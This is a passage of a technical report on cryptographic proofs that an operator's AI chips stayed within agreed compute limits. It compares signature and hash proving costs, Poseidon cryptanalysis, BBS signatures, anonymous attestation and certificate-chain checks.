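where h is a hash of R, the public key Q and the message. This is the check from the Schnorr example, in which 2⁴ and 9×13³ left the same remainder, with the hash in place of the verifier's challenge. Inside a circuit, the hash should also suit the field, or it would cost more than the curve. lambdasistemi's *Cryptography*, the documentation of a blockchain payment project, puts the check at about 7,000 constraints with a suitable hash. That is 80 times fewer than gnark's P-384 circuit and 630 times fewer than the Circom one.

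### The cost for the whole fleet

The table scales these figures to the example fleet's 20,000 signatures. The server times assume the older Circom library's rate of 33,500 constraints a second, and the single-thread times assume that each signature takes as long as one on its own.

| Method | One signature | 20,000 signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Circom circuit, P-384 | 4.4 million constraints | 8.9×10¹⁰ constraints, a month on a 16-core server |
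| gnark circuit, P-384 | 564,000 constraints | 1.1×10¹⁰ constraints, four days on the same server |
| Curve's own field, P-256, server processor, 2024 | 58.8 ms | 20 minutes on one thread |
| Curve's own field, P-256, Mac M4, 2026 | 16.7 ms | 6 minutes on one thread |
| zkVM proof of a Nitro report, P-384 with certificates | $0.13 | $2,600 |
| EdDSA circuit, Jubjub | 7,000 constraints | 1.4×10⁸ constraints, 70 minutes on the same server |

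For P-384, proofs in the curve's own field would take about 3.4 to 4 times as long, or 65 to 80 minutes on the server processor and about 20 minutes on the Mac. Hashing the messages and proving that each key belongs to a real chip would take additional time. If each signature took as long to prove as the whole 183-byte test document, which has two signatures, the fleet would need a little under two hours on one thread for P-256 and perhaps seven hours for P-384.

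Proving takes little computation for a company with 10,000 AI chips and 90 days between proofs. Even the Circom circuit would take seven hours on 100 servers. The computation required is therefore a weak argument against design A, although it was a strong one a few years ago. A bigger obstacle is that the audited software for the fastest method handles P-256, but NVIDIA's chips sign with P-384.

The operator would probably split the proof into smaller ones, because Groth16 on its usual curve can handle circuits of at most 2²⁸ (268 million) constraints, enough to check about 470 P-384 signatures with gnark. The fleet would need 43 proofs. Each could output a Pedersen commitment to the usage of the chips it covers, and the verifier would add these commitments and check one range proof for the total. The proofs are independent, so different machines can make them at the same time.

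For the method that works in the curve's own field, fewer and larger proofs are better, because the size of a Ligero proof grows roughly with the square root of the amount proved. 20,000 separate proofs of 291 kilobytes would take up 5.8 gigabytes, while one proof for everything might take about 40 megabytes. The verifier's work grows in proportion to the number of signatures, because Frigo and shelat designed the system to reduce the phone's work. Checking a proof for three signatures took 23.4 milliseconds on the Mac, so checking the whole fleet would take a few minutes.

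The operator can also avoid proving each closing signature a second time as the next period's opening signature. If one period's proof outputs a single hash over hidden commitments to all the closing counts, the next proof can start from that hash and cover only the new signatures.

### Why chips sign with ECDSA anyway

A chip maker could cut most of the remaining computation by adopting a curve like Jubjub, but certification and policy are reasons not to. The US government's signature standard approves EdDSA only on the curves Ed25519 and Ed448, so customers who need certified hardware could not rely on a Jubjub signature. Policy also favours P-384. Bak advises using it only where a rule requires it, and gives as an example the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite, the US list of algorithms for protecting classified systems.

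Existing hardware is another constraint. Frigo and shelat report that many states that issue identity cards have bought signing hardware that supports only RSA and ECDSA, and that in informal interviews the states seemed unwilling or unable to replace it. The secure chips in phones have the same limit, and Frigo and shelat estimated in their talk that changing the relevant layers of a phone takes about five years. AI chips have fewer manufacturers and buyers, which might make a change quicker, but a new signing circuit can't be added to chips already sold.

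A second kind of key would also need its own step in the factory process that gives each chip its identity key. That step would require the same secrecy and record-keeping, and few customers have asked for the feature.

A circuit-friendly curve also ties the chip to one family of proof systems. Jubjub helps only if the proof uses BLS12-381's field, and zkVMs that work with 31-bit numbers would have to emulate Jubjub's arithmetic just as they emulate P-384's. Chips stay in service for years, and the best way of proving an ECDSA signature changed completely between the Circom library and Google's system. A curve built into a chip today might be out of favor by the time the first proof is due.

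A firmware change could avoid most of these problems. A chip could generate a Jubjub key at startup and use its existing P-384 key to sign a statement that the new key belongs to that chip. The statement contains nothing about usage, so if the parties agree to list the chips' keys openly, the verifier can check all 10,000 statements with ordinary software. The circuit would then check only the Jubjub signatures on the readings, at 7,000 constraints each. The chip's identity would still rest on its P-384 key, and the manufacturer could switch to another curve with a firmware update if a better proof system became available.

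## Which hash function should a compute log use?

The operator has to recompute the chips' hashes inside the proof, whichever hash function they use. NVIDIA's chips use SHA-384, a member of the SHA-2 family, which older proof systems handled very slowly. That was a good reason to give chips a new hash function designed for proofs, but proof systems published in 2026 are fast enough to remove most of that reason.

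### Logs that show deletions

A chip can record its usage every hour and link the entries into a **hash chain**, in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one. If the operator lowers the usage in entry 500, the hash of that entry no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. Correcting entry 501 changes its hash too, so the operator has to correct every later entry, which changes the hash of the last one. The chip has already signed the original last hash, and the operator cannot forge a signature on a different one. Deleting an entry fails for the same reason.

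One signature therefore covers the whole log. Over 90 days, each chip in the example fleet would make 2,160 hourly entries, and the whole fleet would make 21.6 million. If the chips signed every entry separately, proving the signatures would take about 100 hours on one thread, even at the fastest published rate for P-256.

A hash chain does not prove that the log includes its last entries. An operator with a signature from after entry 2,000 could present that signature and leave out the last 160 entries. To prevent this, the chip has to sign the final hash together with the verifier's nonce. A chain also cannot reveal work that the chip never logged.

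To prove a total for the reporting period, the operator needs only the opening and closing readings. It needs a log when a rule depends on when the chip did the work or what kind of work it was. For example, a treaty might also limit the computation in any single day, or an operator might sell some chips halfway through the period. Under a scheme like Dean and Larsen's, which caps only some kinds of work, each entry would also need a category. The hash chain would stop the operator from relabelling a training run afterwards, but not from giving it a false label when logging it.

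To prove what the counter read on day 30, the operator has to hash forward from that day's last entry through the remaining 60 days to the signed end, which takes 1,440 hashes. If the chip instead arranged its entries in a Merkle tree and signed the root, the same proof would take 13 hashes. The tree saves much less for a daily limit, because the operator needs 90 entries from each chip.

### Why SHA-2 was slow to prove

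SHA-256 processes a message in 64-byte blocks, and processing one block is called a compression. Each compression has 64 rounds, in which the function rotates 32-bit words, combines them bit by bit, and adds them, discarding any overflow. A processor does each of these operations in one or a few instructions.

A circuit over a prime field works with large numbers rather than bits, so it has to split every 32-bit word into 32 separate values and prove that each is 0 or 1. The exclusive or (XOR) of two bits a and b, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, becomes a + b − 2ab. Each pair of bits needs a multiplication, so the XOR of two words takes 32 constraints. According to *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash* (Ivezic, 2026), one compression can take tens of thousands of constraints.

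Lookup tables shorten the work. Zcash's *16-bit table chip for SHA-256* describes a table, used by the cryptocurrency Zcash, that spreads out a 16-bit number by putting a zero before each bit. With 4-bit numbers, 6, 5 and 1 (0110, 0101 and 0001) become 00010100, 00010001 and 00000001. These add up to 00100110, which is 00 10 01 10 when split into pairs. The right-hand digits of the pairs give 0010, the XOR of the three numbers. The left-hand digits give 0101, which has a 1 wherever at least two of the three numbers do. SHA-256 uses both results, and the circuit gets them from one ordinary addition, although it still has to look up every piece.

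### How Poseidon avoids bits

Poseidon, which Lorenzo Grassi and four colleagues published in 2019, works directly on elements of the proof system's field. It keeps a short list of field elements, called the state, and changes it in rounds. Each round adds fixed constants to the elements, raises elements to a small power, and mixes them by multiplying the state by a fixed matrix.

A small example starts with a state of two numbers, (2, 5), in the field where numbers wrap around at 23. The first step adds the constants 1 and 3, giving (3, 8). Cubing gives 27 and 512, which wrap around to 4 and 6. If the mixing step replaces (a, b) with (2a + b, a + 3b), the new state is (14, 22). In a circuit, each cube requires two multiplications, while adding constants and multiplying by fixed numbers require practically no work.

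To reduce multiplications further, Poseidon cubes every element only in its first and last rounds, called full rounds. In the partial rounds between them, it cubes one element, and the mixing spreads the effect to the others. One version has 16 elements of 31 bits, eight full rounds and 20 partial rounds. It needs 8×16 + 20 = 148 cubes, or 296 multiplications, to process almost as much data as one SHA-256 compression. If all 28 rounds were full, it would need about three times as many. Similar functions include Rescue, MiMC and Poseidon2, a faster successor to Poseidon.

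These functions have two practical drawbacks. Like the Jubjub curve, each version of Poseidon is efficient to prove in only one field. Programmers also have to choose details that the SHA-2 standard specifies, such as how to pad short messages. A Poseidon library for smart contracts filled unused positions with zeros, and Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-32129* explains that a list of values therefore had the same hash as the same list with a zero added at the end. In a compute log with that flaw, an entry missing its final value could pass for one whose final value was zero. Giving all entries the same length would prevent this.

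### Two years of attacks

The simple arithmetic that makes Poseidon fast to prove also makes it easier to attack. Each output is a polynomial in the inputs, and every round of cubing triples the degree, which reaches 59,049 after ten rounds. An attacker can try to solve the resulting equations, so Poseidon needs enough rounds to make them too large to solve.

In November 2024 the Ethereum Foundation, which funds development of the Ethereum blockchain, started paying researchers to find out how many rounds are enough for Poseidon. The IACR (2024), the association of academic cryptographers, published a notice that December giving the programme's total fund as $500,000. *Poseidon Cryptanalysis Initiative 2024–2026* (Khovratovich, 2026) gives a later budget of more than $1.5 million. Khovratovich is one of Poseidon's designers, but the designers take no part in decisions on grants and bounties.

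Many of the bounties are for the constrained-input, constrained-output (CICO) problem. Antonio Sanso, who helps run the programme, defines it as finding an input that begins with zero and whose output also begins with zero. With a good hash function, an attacker should have no better method than trying inputs until one works.

Researchers have solved the problem for weakened versions. Bak, Bariant and colleagues (2026), in *Claiming bounties on small scale Poseidon and Poseidon2 instances*, solved the first three challenges on each of two small-field versions of Poseidon2. By May 2026 other entrants had submitted a solution for the 16-element Poseidon with six full rounds and eight partial rounds. The recommended version has eight full rounds and 20 partial rounds.

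The programme also offers prizes for collisions, pairs of inputs with the same hash, in the full 28-round version. In April 2026 somebody claimed the first, $32,000 for a pair whose hashes agree in three output elements. Three elements hold only about 93 bits, so a brute-force search would find such a pair after about 10¹⁴ hashes, and the claim isn't evidence of a weakness. Each additional element multiplies the number of hashes needed by about 46,000. The prize for four elements was still open in May.

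The most damaging result concerned Poseidon2, a faster successor to Poseidon that uses a simpler mixing matrix in its partial rounds. In February 2026, Merz and Rodríguez García of ETH Zurich showed that an attacker can exploit this matrix to skip several full rounds. Khovratovich says this does not break the recommended versions outright but substantially reduces their safety margin, and the programme moved its bounties back to the original Poseidon. The original's matrix mixes as thoroughly as a matrix can, and Khovratovich argues that no attacker can skip four rounds in this way. It is not known whether an attacker could skip three.

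*How to Attack Poseidon via Smart Subspace Restriction* (Bhati, Tariq and Ashur, 2026) attacks 28 of the 31 rounds of a 24-element version. The attacked version keeps only one of the four full rounds that the recommended version has at the start, and those opening rounds best resist this attack. Against a version with two opening full rounds, the attack reaches 20 rounds in total.

In *Midpoint Reset*, Jo (2026) found two inputs to a modified version of Poseidon that produce outputs agreeing in all 16 elements after all 28 rounds. Jo fixed the round constants first, then designed a mixing matrix to suit them, and the matrix passed the prescribed security checks. Standard Poseidon does not use this matrix, so the collision doesn't affect existing systems, but it shows how somebody could plant a weakness. If two rival states were to adopt Poseidon for a treaty, neither should let the other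 supply the matrix. They could generate the constants and the matrix together from a public phrase by a fixed rule.

Nobody has published a practical attack on a recommended version of Poseidon with all its rounds. Simula's *Strengthening trust in the cryptographic algorithm "Poseidon"*, which the Foundation funded, found no sign that algebraic attacks threaten the versions in practical use, though some unusual versions were weaker than earlier analysis had predicted.

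It remains hard to estimate how much computation a full attack would take. Zhao and Ding (2025), in *Breaking Poseidon Challenges with Graeffe Transforms*, concluded that the usual formula for one type of attack may understate the attacker's work. Bhati and colleagues found that the usual formula for another type greatly overstates it. For one weakened version, their method cut the estimate for the main step from about 2⁵⁶⁰ operations to 2¹²¹. Designers use such estimates to choose the number of rounds, so errors this large are a reason for caution even without a break.

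AI has so far made little difference to this comparison. In July 2026 Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos to look for weaknesses in ciphers and hash functions. Ivezic reports that the model improved attacks on Poseidon by less than a factor of ten, about the same as for the old hash function SHA-1. The cryptographer Aumasson (2026) points out in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* that the model's best attack on the standard cipher AES-128 covered seven of the cipher's ten rounds.

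### The return to ordinary hashes

The Ethereum Foundation paused the collision prize on 1 August 2026. On 13 August Justin Drake, a researcher at the Foundation, announced that the plans for Ethereum's base layer would switch from Poseidon to SHA or BLAKE, another family of conventional hash functions. Ivezic notes that one researcher's announcement does not bind Ethereum's developers, and that blockchain systems already using Poseidon need not change.

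The Foundation then compared five candidates, and on 24 November its researchers recommended Keccak-256, the hash function Ethereum already uses for addresses. *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'* (Danga, 2026) reports that they wanted a function with the largest body of published attacks and a wide safety margin. BLAKE3 is much faster to prove, but they rejected it because few researchers have attacked it and it has only seven rounds.

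Drake abandoned Poseidon because proof systems had become fast enough at ordinary hashes, not because of a new attack. They had become faster because their designers moved to binary fields, where 1 + 1 = 0, so adding two bits is the same as taking their XOR. Additions take almost no work to prove, so XOR, which used to require 32 constraints per word, now adds very little. Rotations only rearrange bits. The prover's main work is multiplication, which for single bits is the same as AND.

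Frigo and shelat already used a binary field for hashing in their identity-card system. *Flock* (Bünz, Rothblum and Wang, June 2026) describes a system for proving very large numbers of hashes at once. On one core of an Apple M4 Max laptop processor, it proves about 42,000 SHA-256 compressions a second, or 30,000 runs of the function inside Keccak. In an older post, *Boosting Lasso+Jolt through faster commitments*, a16z crypto expected binary-field proofs to reach a little over 5,000 of these Keccak runs a second on one server thread.

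Flock gets much of its speed from using an identical circuit for every item in a batch, which lets the prover avoid the machinery that general systems need to connect arbitrary steps and track memory. Rothblum writes in an article for the company Succinct that proving a hash this way takes less than 250 times as long as computing it, while zkVMs take ten thousand to a million times as long. Flock can also prove hash chains and Merkle paths, the two structures that a compute log needs.

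*BinarySpartan* (Setty, 2026) followed in August and proves 401,000 SHA-256 compressions a second on the 12 performance cores of the same type of processor. Setty found that it matches or exceeds Flock's best speed on each of three hash functions. It needs no trusted setup, and its security depends on a hash function. It also handles single messages well, proving the hash of a two-kilobyte message in 6.2 milliseconds.

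Rothblum advises against using Flock in production yet because it is a research prototype. Flock proves batches of one fixed circuit, not general programs, so an operator would need another system for the signatures and would have to link the two proofs, as Frigo and shelat do with their tags. Proofs of this type also do not hide their inputs unless the designers add a further step. A compute log needs that step, and Rothblum lists two 2026 papers on adding it. Binary-field systems have also had serious bugs. Ivezic reports that in March the security firm OtterSec found a faulty Fiat-Shamir transform in six zkVMs, including Binius64, the fastest binary-field system before Flock.

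### Hashing for the example fleet

A reading of just over 100 bytes takes two SHA-256 compressions, so the 20,000 readings need 40,000. An hourly log entry can fit into one block, with 32 bytes for the previous hash and 20 bytes for the counter, the time and the boot count. The device identity and firmware hash would go in the signed reading at the end. With this layout, the fleet's log needs 21.6 million compressions.

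The table compares the time for both jobs. The Groth16 rows assume 30,000 constraints for a SHA-256 compression, 300 for Poseidon, and the older server speed of 33,500 constraints a second. The row for Google's system, which Frigo and shelat designed, assumes 5.3 milliseconds per block.

| Method | 20,000 readings | Hourly log for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 in a Groth16 circuit, 16-core server | 10 hours | 7 months |
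| Poseidon in a Groth16 circuit, 16-core server | 6 minutes | 2 days |
| SHA-256 in Google's system | 4 minutes | 32 hours |
| SHA-256 in Flock, one laptop core | 1 second | 9 minutes |
| SHA-256 in BinarySpartan, 12 laptop cores | under a second | 1 minute |

In the first row, proving the hourly log would take more than twice as long as the reporting period, so Poseidon was once the only practical choice for a detailed log. It was never essential for the readings alone, because the ten hours they take to prove is much less than the four days the same server would need for the P-384 signatures.

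Newer prime-field systems are also much faster than the Groth16 row suggests. Rothblum estimates that Flock is 10 to 40 times as fast as Plonky3, a widely used prime-field system, so Plonky3 would take between an hour and a half and six hours to prove the hourly log. At BinarySpartan's speed, a log with an entry every second would take 54 hours, well within a 90-day period.

These figures are for SHA-256, but NVIDIA's chips hash with SHA-384. SHA-384's compression function processes blocks twice as large, with 64-bit words and 80 rounds, so each block takes about two and a half times as many bit operations. Each reading needs one or two blocks. If proving time scales with the number of operations, Flock would take roughly one to two and a half seconds to prove the 20,000 readings.

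### What a chip should use

There is little reason now to switch chips to a new hash function. By the estimate above, Google's system could prove the readings in minutes and the hourly log in a day and a half, and security reviewers have already examined it. The faster prototypes would be worth using only for much larger fleets or much finer-grained logs.

Poseidon still has an advantage if the chips sign with a curve such as Jubjub and the operator wants a single Groth16 proof of a few hundred bytes. Using SHA-256 instead would add at least 60,000 constraints per reading to a signature check that otherwise takes 7,000. Small proofs are useful on a blockchain, but a regulator who receives one file every 90 days can accept a proof of several megabytes.

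SHA-384 is a better choice than Keccak for today's chips. NVIDIA's chips already include it, and manufacturers, regulators and rival states have had more than two decades to examine the SHA-2 family. Ethereum's researchers picked Keccak partly because Ethereum's software already includes it, so its developers didn't need to add another hash function.

How easily the parties could change the function later also matters. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026), Ethereum users may be able to switch signature schemes one by one, but the cryptography the network uses to reach agreement can change only in a coordinated upgrade. The Foundation therefore wants that cryptography thoroughly tested before rollout. In a chip, the hash that checks firmware at startup is often fixed in the hardware, but the log's hash can be part of the firmware, where the manufacturer can replace it.

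Each log entry could start with a number that identifies its hash function, so that the parties could switch functions later. To make the switch, the chip would put the last hash of the old log into the first entry of the new one, hash that entry with the new function and sign the result. The old entries would stay protected as long as the switch came before anybody could forge the old hash.

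## Can another kind of signature do without the circuit?

An ECDSA signature needs a circuit because checking it involves a hash and treats a point's coordinate as an ordinary number, and Schnorr's protocol can't handle either step. Other signatures can be checked using only sums of points multiplied by numbers, so a longer version of Schnorr's protocol is enough to prove that an operator holds a valid one. The leading scheme is BBS, which Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham introduced in 2004. BBS easily hides the count but does not by itself hide which chip made the reading.

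### Signing a list of numbers

A BBS signer signs a list of numbers, v₁ to vₙ. Everyone agrees on fixed points P and H₁ to Hₙ, and nobody knows how they are related. The signer has a private key d, chooses a number e, and computes

B = P + v₁H₁ + … + vₙHₙ and A = B/(d + e).

The signature is A and e, which total 80 bytes however long the list is. Dividing by d + e means multiplying by its reciprocal, so only someone who knows d can do it.

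In the toy group, let P = 2, H₁ = 3, d = 7 and e = 6, and let the list contain only the count 5. B is 2 × 3⁵ = 486, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23. The sum d + e is 13, which leaves 2 when divided by 11, so A is the group element that gives 3 when squared. A is therefore 16, because 16² = 256 leaves 3 when divided by 23.

The verifier has to check that (d + e)A = B without knowing d. It uses a pairing, a function that takes one point from each of two groups and gives a result that depends only on the product of their multipliers. If G and G′ are fixed points in the two groups, pairing 2G with 3G′ gives the same result as pairing 6G with G′. The signer's public key is dG′, so the verifier can check whether pairing A with dG′ + eG′ gives the same result as pairing B with G′. Curves like P-256 and P-384 have no usable pairing, so BBS needs a curve that does, usually BLS12-381.

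The 2004 papers that described BBS did not prove it secure. A 2006 variant, BBS+, added another random number to each signature to make a proof possible. Standards bodies worked on BBS+ until 2023, when *Revisiting BBS Signatures* (Tessaro and Zhu) proved that the shorter original was secure too. They switched to BBS straight away, according to *A Tale of BBS Credentials* (Tessaro, 2026).

### Hiding the count and then adding it

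To prove that it holds a signature without showing it, the operator picks a random number r and publishes two points, Ā = rA and B̄ = r(B − eA). If the signature is valid, B̄ is exactly d times Ā, and the verifier can check this with the pairing. The operator still has to show that B̄ comes from a properly formed list. It rearranges the equations into

P + (the revealed values' terms) = (1/r)B̄ + (e/r)Ā − (the hidden values' terms).

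Every secret in this equation only multiplies a point that the verifier knows, so Schnorr's protocol can prove that the equation holds. *The BBS Signature Scheme* (Looker, Kalos and colleagues, 2025) specifies a version in which the proof takes 272 bytes plus 32 for each hidden value.

The operator can attach a fresh Pedersen commitment to any hidden value. It uses the same random number for that value in the Schnorr proofs for the signature and the commitment, so a single answer has to satisfy both equations. Kalos and Bernstein (2026) call this committed disclosure in *Blind BBS Signatures*. Bormann (2026), in *BBS and Modular Sub-proofs with JSON Web Proofs*, builds on it in a draft format for digital identity documents. The holder can prove that a hidden expiry date is in the future by attaching a range proof over a range of up to 2⁶⁴ values. The issuer has to sign the date as a number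 instead of hashing it first, and a chip would have to sign its count the same way.

A chip could sign the list (device, period, count) with BBS. The operator would then reveal the period, hide the device and count, and attach a commitment to the count. Each proof takes about 416 bytes, so the fleet's 20,000 readings need about 8.3 megabytes. The rest works as in design B, with one range proof for the total and no circuit.

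### The public key identifies the chip

The verifier needs the signer's public key to check a BBS proof. If every chip has its own key, that key identifies the chip even though the proof hides the device number. BBS would then give the operator no advantage over design B, where chips sign commitments with ordinary ECDSA and the verifier also learns which chips reported in each period.

If all chips shared one key, the readings would look alike, but anyone who extracted the key from a single chip could forge readings for the whole fleet.

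**Direct anonymous attestation** solves this by having the manufacturer make the BBS signature. The chip has its own secret number, k, and the manufacturer certifies k without seeing it:

1. The chip generates k and sends the manufacturer a commitment to it, with a Schnorr proof that it knows k.
2. The manufacturer confirms that the request comes from a genuine chip, in the factory or by checking a signature from the chip's identity key. It then adds the commitment to B and signs the result. The chip now has a credential, a BBS signature on a number that only the chip knows.
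3. To sign a reading, the chip and the operator's server together prove that they know a number the manufacturer has certified. They include the reading in the Fiat-Shamir hash, so the proof is valid only for that reading.
4. The verifier checks the proof with the manufacturer's public key, which is the same for every chip.

The reading would contain a commitment to the count, as in design B. The manufacturer never learns k, which is useful because the manufacturer may be based in the verifier's country. However, the credential shows only that the chip is genuine, so the operator still has to prove that the chip is on the registry and has not been revoked.

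### One report per chip

Anonymity would let an idle chip report twice and use its second reading in place of a busy chip's. A **pseudonym** prevents this. The parties hash the name of the reporting period to a curve point J, and the chip publishes kJ with each reading, along with a proof that it used its certified k. A chip's pseudonym stays the same throughout a period, so the verifier can reject duplicates. Pseudonyms from different periods look unrelated. In the toy group, a chip with k = 7 has the pseudonym 2 when J = 3 and 8 when J = 4. On a real curve, nobody knows a feasible way, without a large quantum computer, to tell that two such points share a multiplier.

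The verifier expects the same 10,000 pseudonyms in the opening and closing readings. At the boundary between two periods, the chip has to store its count and sign it twice, once under the old pseudonym and once under the new one, with different blinding values. Using one signature for both would link the two periods, and reading the counter again for the second signature would leave the work done in between uncounted.

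This works only if the manufacturer certifies one secret per chip. *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026) has the signer add its own random number to the secret, so that a thief can't get a second credential for a stolen secret. Frigo and shelat point out that anonymous credentials are attractive to copy because observers can't spot the copies. In this scheme, a thief who extracted a chip's k could invent readings for that chip, but would still have only one pseudonym per period and so could falsify only that chip's count.

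A quantum computer could calculate k from a single pseudonym and link all of that chip's readings. To prevent this, Kalos and Bernstein propose giving each holder several secrets and combining them differently for each context. The pseudonyms then stay unlinkable as long as each holder has fewer pseudonyms than secrets. Ten years of quarterly reports would require 41 secrets and add about 1.3 kilobytes to each proof.

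### What became of Intel's version

Intel began building Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a variant of direct anonymous attestation, into its chipsets in 2008. Each chip has its own private key, and one public key verifies the signatures of a group of chips. Intel later used EPID for SGX, its technology for isolated programs, so that a program could prove it was running on a genuine Intel chip. Verifiers had to send the signatures to an Intel service. Data-centre customers wanted to check their own servers without contacting Intel, and they didn't need those servers to be anonymous. Intel added ordinary ECDSA attestation for them and shut down the EPID service in April 2025.

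The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most PCs, has a similar history. Its current standard, TPM 2.0, includes direct anonymous attestation, but few applications use it. WebAuthn, the web standard for logging in with a device's hardware key, supported it in its first version and dropped it in the second. The secure chips in phones do not offer direct anonymous attestation, according to Lehmann and Zacharakis's *Device Binding for Anonymous Credentials on Legacy Phones*.

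These precedents show that cheap hardware can do the cryptography. They also suggest that the cryptography fell out of use because few customers cared about hiding which machine had signed, though an operator reporting to a rival state would care.

### What the chip and the verifier would need

The chip doesn't have to compute pairings. For each reading it needs about five multiplications of curve points: two for the commitment to the count, one for the pseudonym, and two for its part of the Schnorr proof. The server can do the rest. But these multiplications are on the curve BLS12-381, while NVIDIA's chips sign on P-384. The coordinates on BLS12-381 have 381 bits, so hardware built for 384-bit numbers might handle them if its firmware can load a different prime. Otherwise, the chip would have to do the arithmetic in software.

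The verifier can merge the pairing checks for all 20,000 readings into one, because every credential comes from the same manufacturer's key. Some versions of BBS avoid pairings. Tessaro describes one in which the verifier holds the issuer's private key and another in which the issuer helps to prepare each proof. Neither would suit rival states. In the first, the verifier could create credentials for chips that don't exist.

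BBS is also not yet a finished standard. IETF's *The BBS Signature Scheme* (2026), revised in January 2026, is still a draft and is intended as an informational document, not an internet standard. The drafts that add commitments and pseudonyms are less advanced, and the pseudonym draft still has a placeholder for its security argument. Like Jubjub signatures, BBS falls outside the US government's signature standard, so a chip maker couldn't offer it as a certified feature.

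BBS also gets weaker as a key signs more messages. *On the Concrete Security of BBS/BBS+ Signatures* (Chairattana-Apirom and Tessaro, 2025) shows that this weakness is real and not just a gap in the security proofs. It matters little for chips, because a manufacturer would sign only once per chip, and by Tessaro's figures, breaking a key that had made 140 trillion signatures would still take about 2¹⁰⁴ steps.

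Whoever holds the manufacturer's signing key can certify chips that don't exist as having low counts. Two states might want to split that key so that neither could use it alone. Joint signing is awkward with BBS because, according to the explainer *BBS+ signatures* (2024), it needs either preparation in advance or several rounds of messages. That would be tolerable for a signature that each chip needs only once.

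A large quantum computer would break BBS, as it would ECDSA. An attacker could use one to calculate the manufacturer's private key from the public key and forge credentials. Looker and colleagues stress that the values hidden in old proofs would stay hidden, even from an attacker with unlimited computing power.

### Keeping ordinary signatures in the chip

Europe's planned digital identity wallet ran into the same mismatch, because phones' secure chips can't use curves with pairings. Lehmann and Zacharakis report that the first version of the wallet will instead use batches of single-use credentials. AI chips could do the same. Each chip would generate 40 ordinary keys, one for each quarter of the next ten years, and the manufacturer would give each key a certificate stating only the quarter and the chip model. The verifier would see 10,000 unfamiliar keys every quarter, and the scheme would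 need no new cryptography. But the manufacturer would know which keys belonged to which chip and could tell the verifier.

Lehmann and Zacharakis link BBS signatures to ECDSA in a way that avoids this problem. The issuer splits the coordinates of the device's ordinary P-256 public key into four numbers and signs them with BBS. The device signs a fresh message with ECDSA as usual, and the holder proves that the signature is valid under the hidden key in the credential.

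The proof is far simpler than the ones in a general ECDSA circuit because the message is public, so nothing has to be hashed inside the proof. The signature is also used only once, so the holder can reveal its point R. Dividing the ECDSA equation by x gives

(z/x)R = (m/x)G + Q,

in which only the number z/x and the public key Q are secret. The holder picks a random number t, commits to the point tR, and receives a 128-bit challenge c. It replies with s = t + c(z/x). Normally the verifier would now check the reply itself, but it can't see Q or tR. The holder therefore proves that the hidden points tR and cQ add up to a point that the verifier can calculate. The number c is public and half as long as z/x, which roughly halves the point arithmetic in the circuit.

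Lehmann and Zacharakis tested three ways of proving this last step on an ordinary laptop.

| Method | Proof size | Proving | Checking | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletproofs on the curve T-256 | 1.46 KB | 344 ms | 54 ms | Relies on a non-standard curve |
| Plonk, a general proof system | 3.2 KB | 2.6 s | Negligible | Slow proving, trusted setup |
| Schnorr-type proofs, no circuit | 172 KB | 356 ms | 680 ms | Large proofs |

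T-256's group has exactly as many elements as P-256's coordinate field, so the circuit doesn't have to emulate any arithmetic. A short additional proof shows that the commitments on T-256 and BLS12-381 contain the same key.

For the fleet's 20,000 readings, the smallest version would take just under two hours to prove on such a laptop and 18 minutes to check, and the proofs would total 29 megabytes. That is about as long as the estimate for Google's system on P-256, so speed is not a reason to switch. Lehmann and Zacharakis argue that a small, fixed circuit is easier to standardise and certify than one that handles the whole document. Efforts to standardise general circuit-based proofs have gone on for more than eight years without agreement.

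The bridge would also work with chips already sold, because the manufacturer could issue the credentials from its own servers and the chips would keep their existing kind of key. The chips would still need new firmware that signs a commitment to the count, because the bridge does not hide the signed message. Lehmann and Zacharakis also assume that the device is honest. A chip with a backdoor could choose an R that its manufacturer would recognise, so the chip and server would have to generate R jointly, as in designs B and C.

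The bridge handles only P-256, but NVIDIA's chips sign with P-384. Someone would first have to find a curve that matches P-384 the way T-256 matches P-256, and then persuade both sides to trust it.

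## How can a proof show that a hidden key belongs to a genuine, unrevoked chip?

A valid signature shows only that the signer held a certain private key. The operator could generate 10,000 keys on a laptop, sign 10,000 low readings with them and prove that every signature is valid. So the proof must also show that each key belongs to a real chip, that nobody has revoked the key, and that the chip was running firmware that counts correctly.

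### From the chip's key to the root

On an H100, Gu and colleagues found five certificates between the key that signs a report and the root.

| Certificate | Who signs it | Where a verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The chip, with its device identity key | The chip |
| Device identity | NVIDIA's provisioner | The chip |
| Provisioner | NVIDIA's authority for that chip model | The driver |
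| Model | NVIDIA's root | The driver |
| Root | Itself | The verifier's own copy |

The verifier uses its own copy of the root because a tampered driver could supply a false one. The other four signatures almost certainly use ECDSA on P-384 with SHA-384. NVIDIA's chips sign their reports with that scheme, and the sample certificate for the H100's generation in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* for its certificate status service uses it too. Other devices have longer chains, such as the BlueField-3 network processor, whose chain has six levels according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.

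For each certificate in the chain, the proof has to cover hashing the certificate, checking the signature on the hash with the key from the certificate above, and extracting the key for the next certificate down. The signed part of NVIDIA's sample certificate is 513 bytes, so hashing it takes five SHA-384 blocks, compared with one or two for a reading. Extracting the key requires parsing, because names, dates and serial numbers vary in length and shift the key's position. A circuit that read from the wrong position might accept a key that an attacker had planted in a name field.

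Checking signatures takes most of the computation. In Bak's zkVM program, each extra link in the certificate chain adds about 3.9 million cycles with P-256, a third of what the shortest chain needs. With P-384, each link would add about 16 million. Bak estimates that hashing and parsing make up less than 2% of the cycles in the RSA version of the program.

To prove the whole chain for every reading in the example fleet, an operator would have to check 100,000 signatures, compared with 20,000 for the readings alone. But thousands of chips share the upper certificates, and a chip's two readings normally share the lower ones, so checking each certificate only once reduces the total to about 40,000.

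### How proofs about certificates became practical

*Cinderella* (Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, 2016) replaced whole chains of certificates with one 288-byte proof. It targeted web connections and online voting, where anyone who checks an ordinary certificate can see its owner's details.

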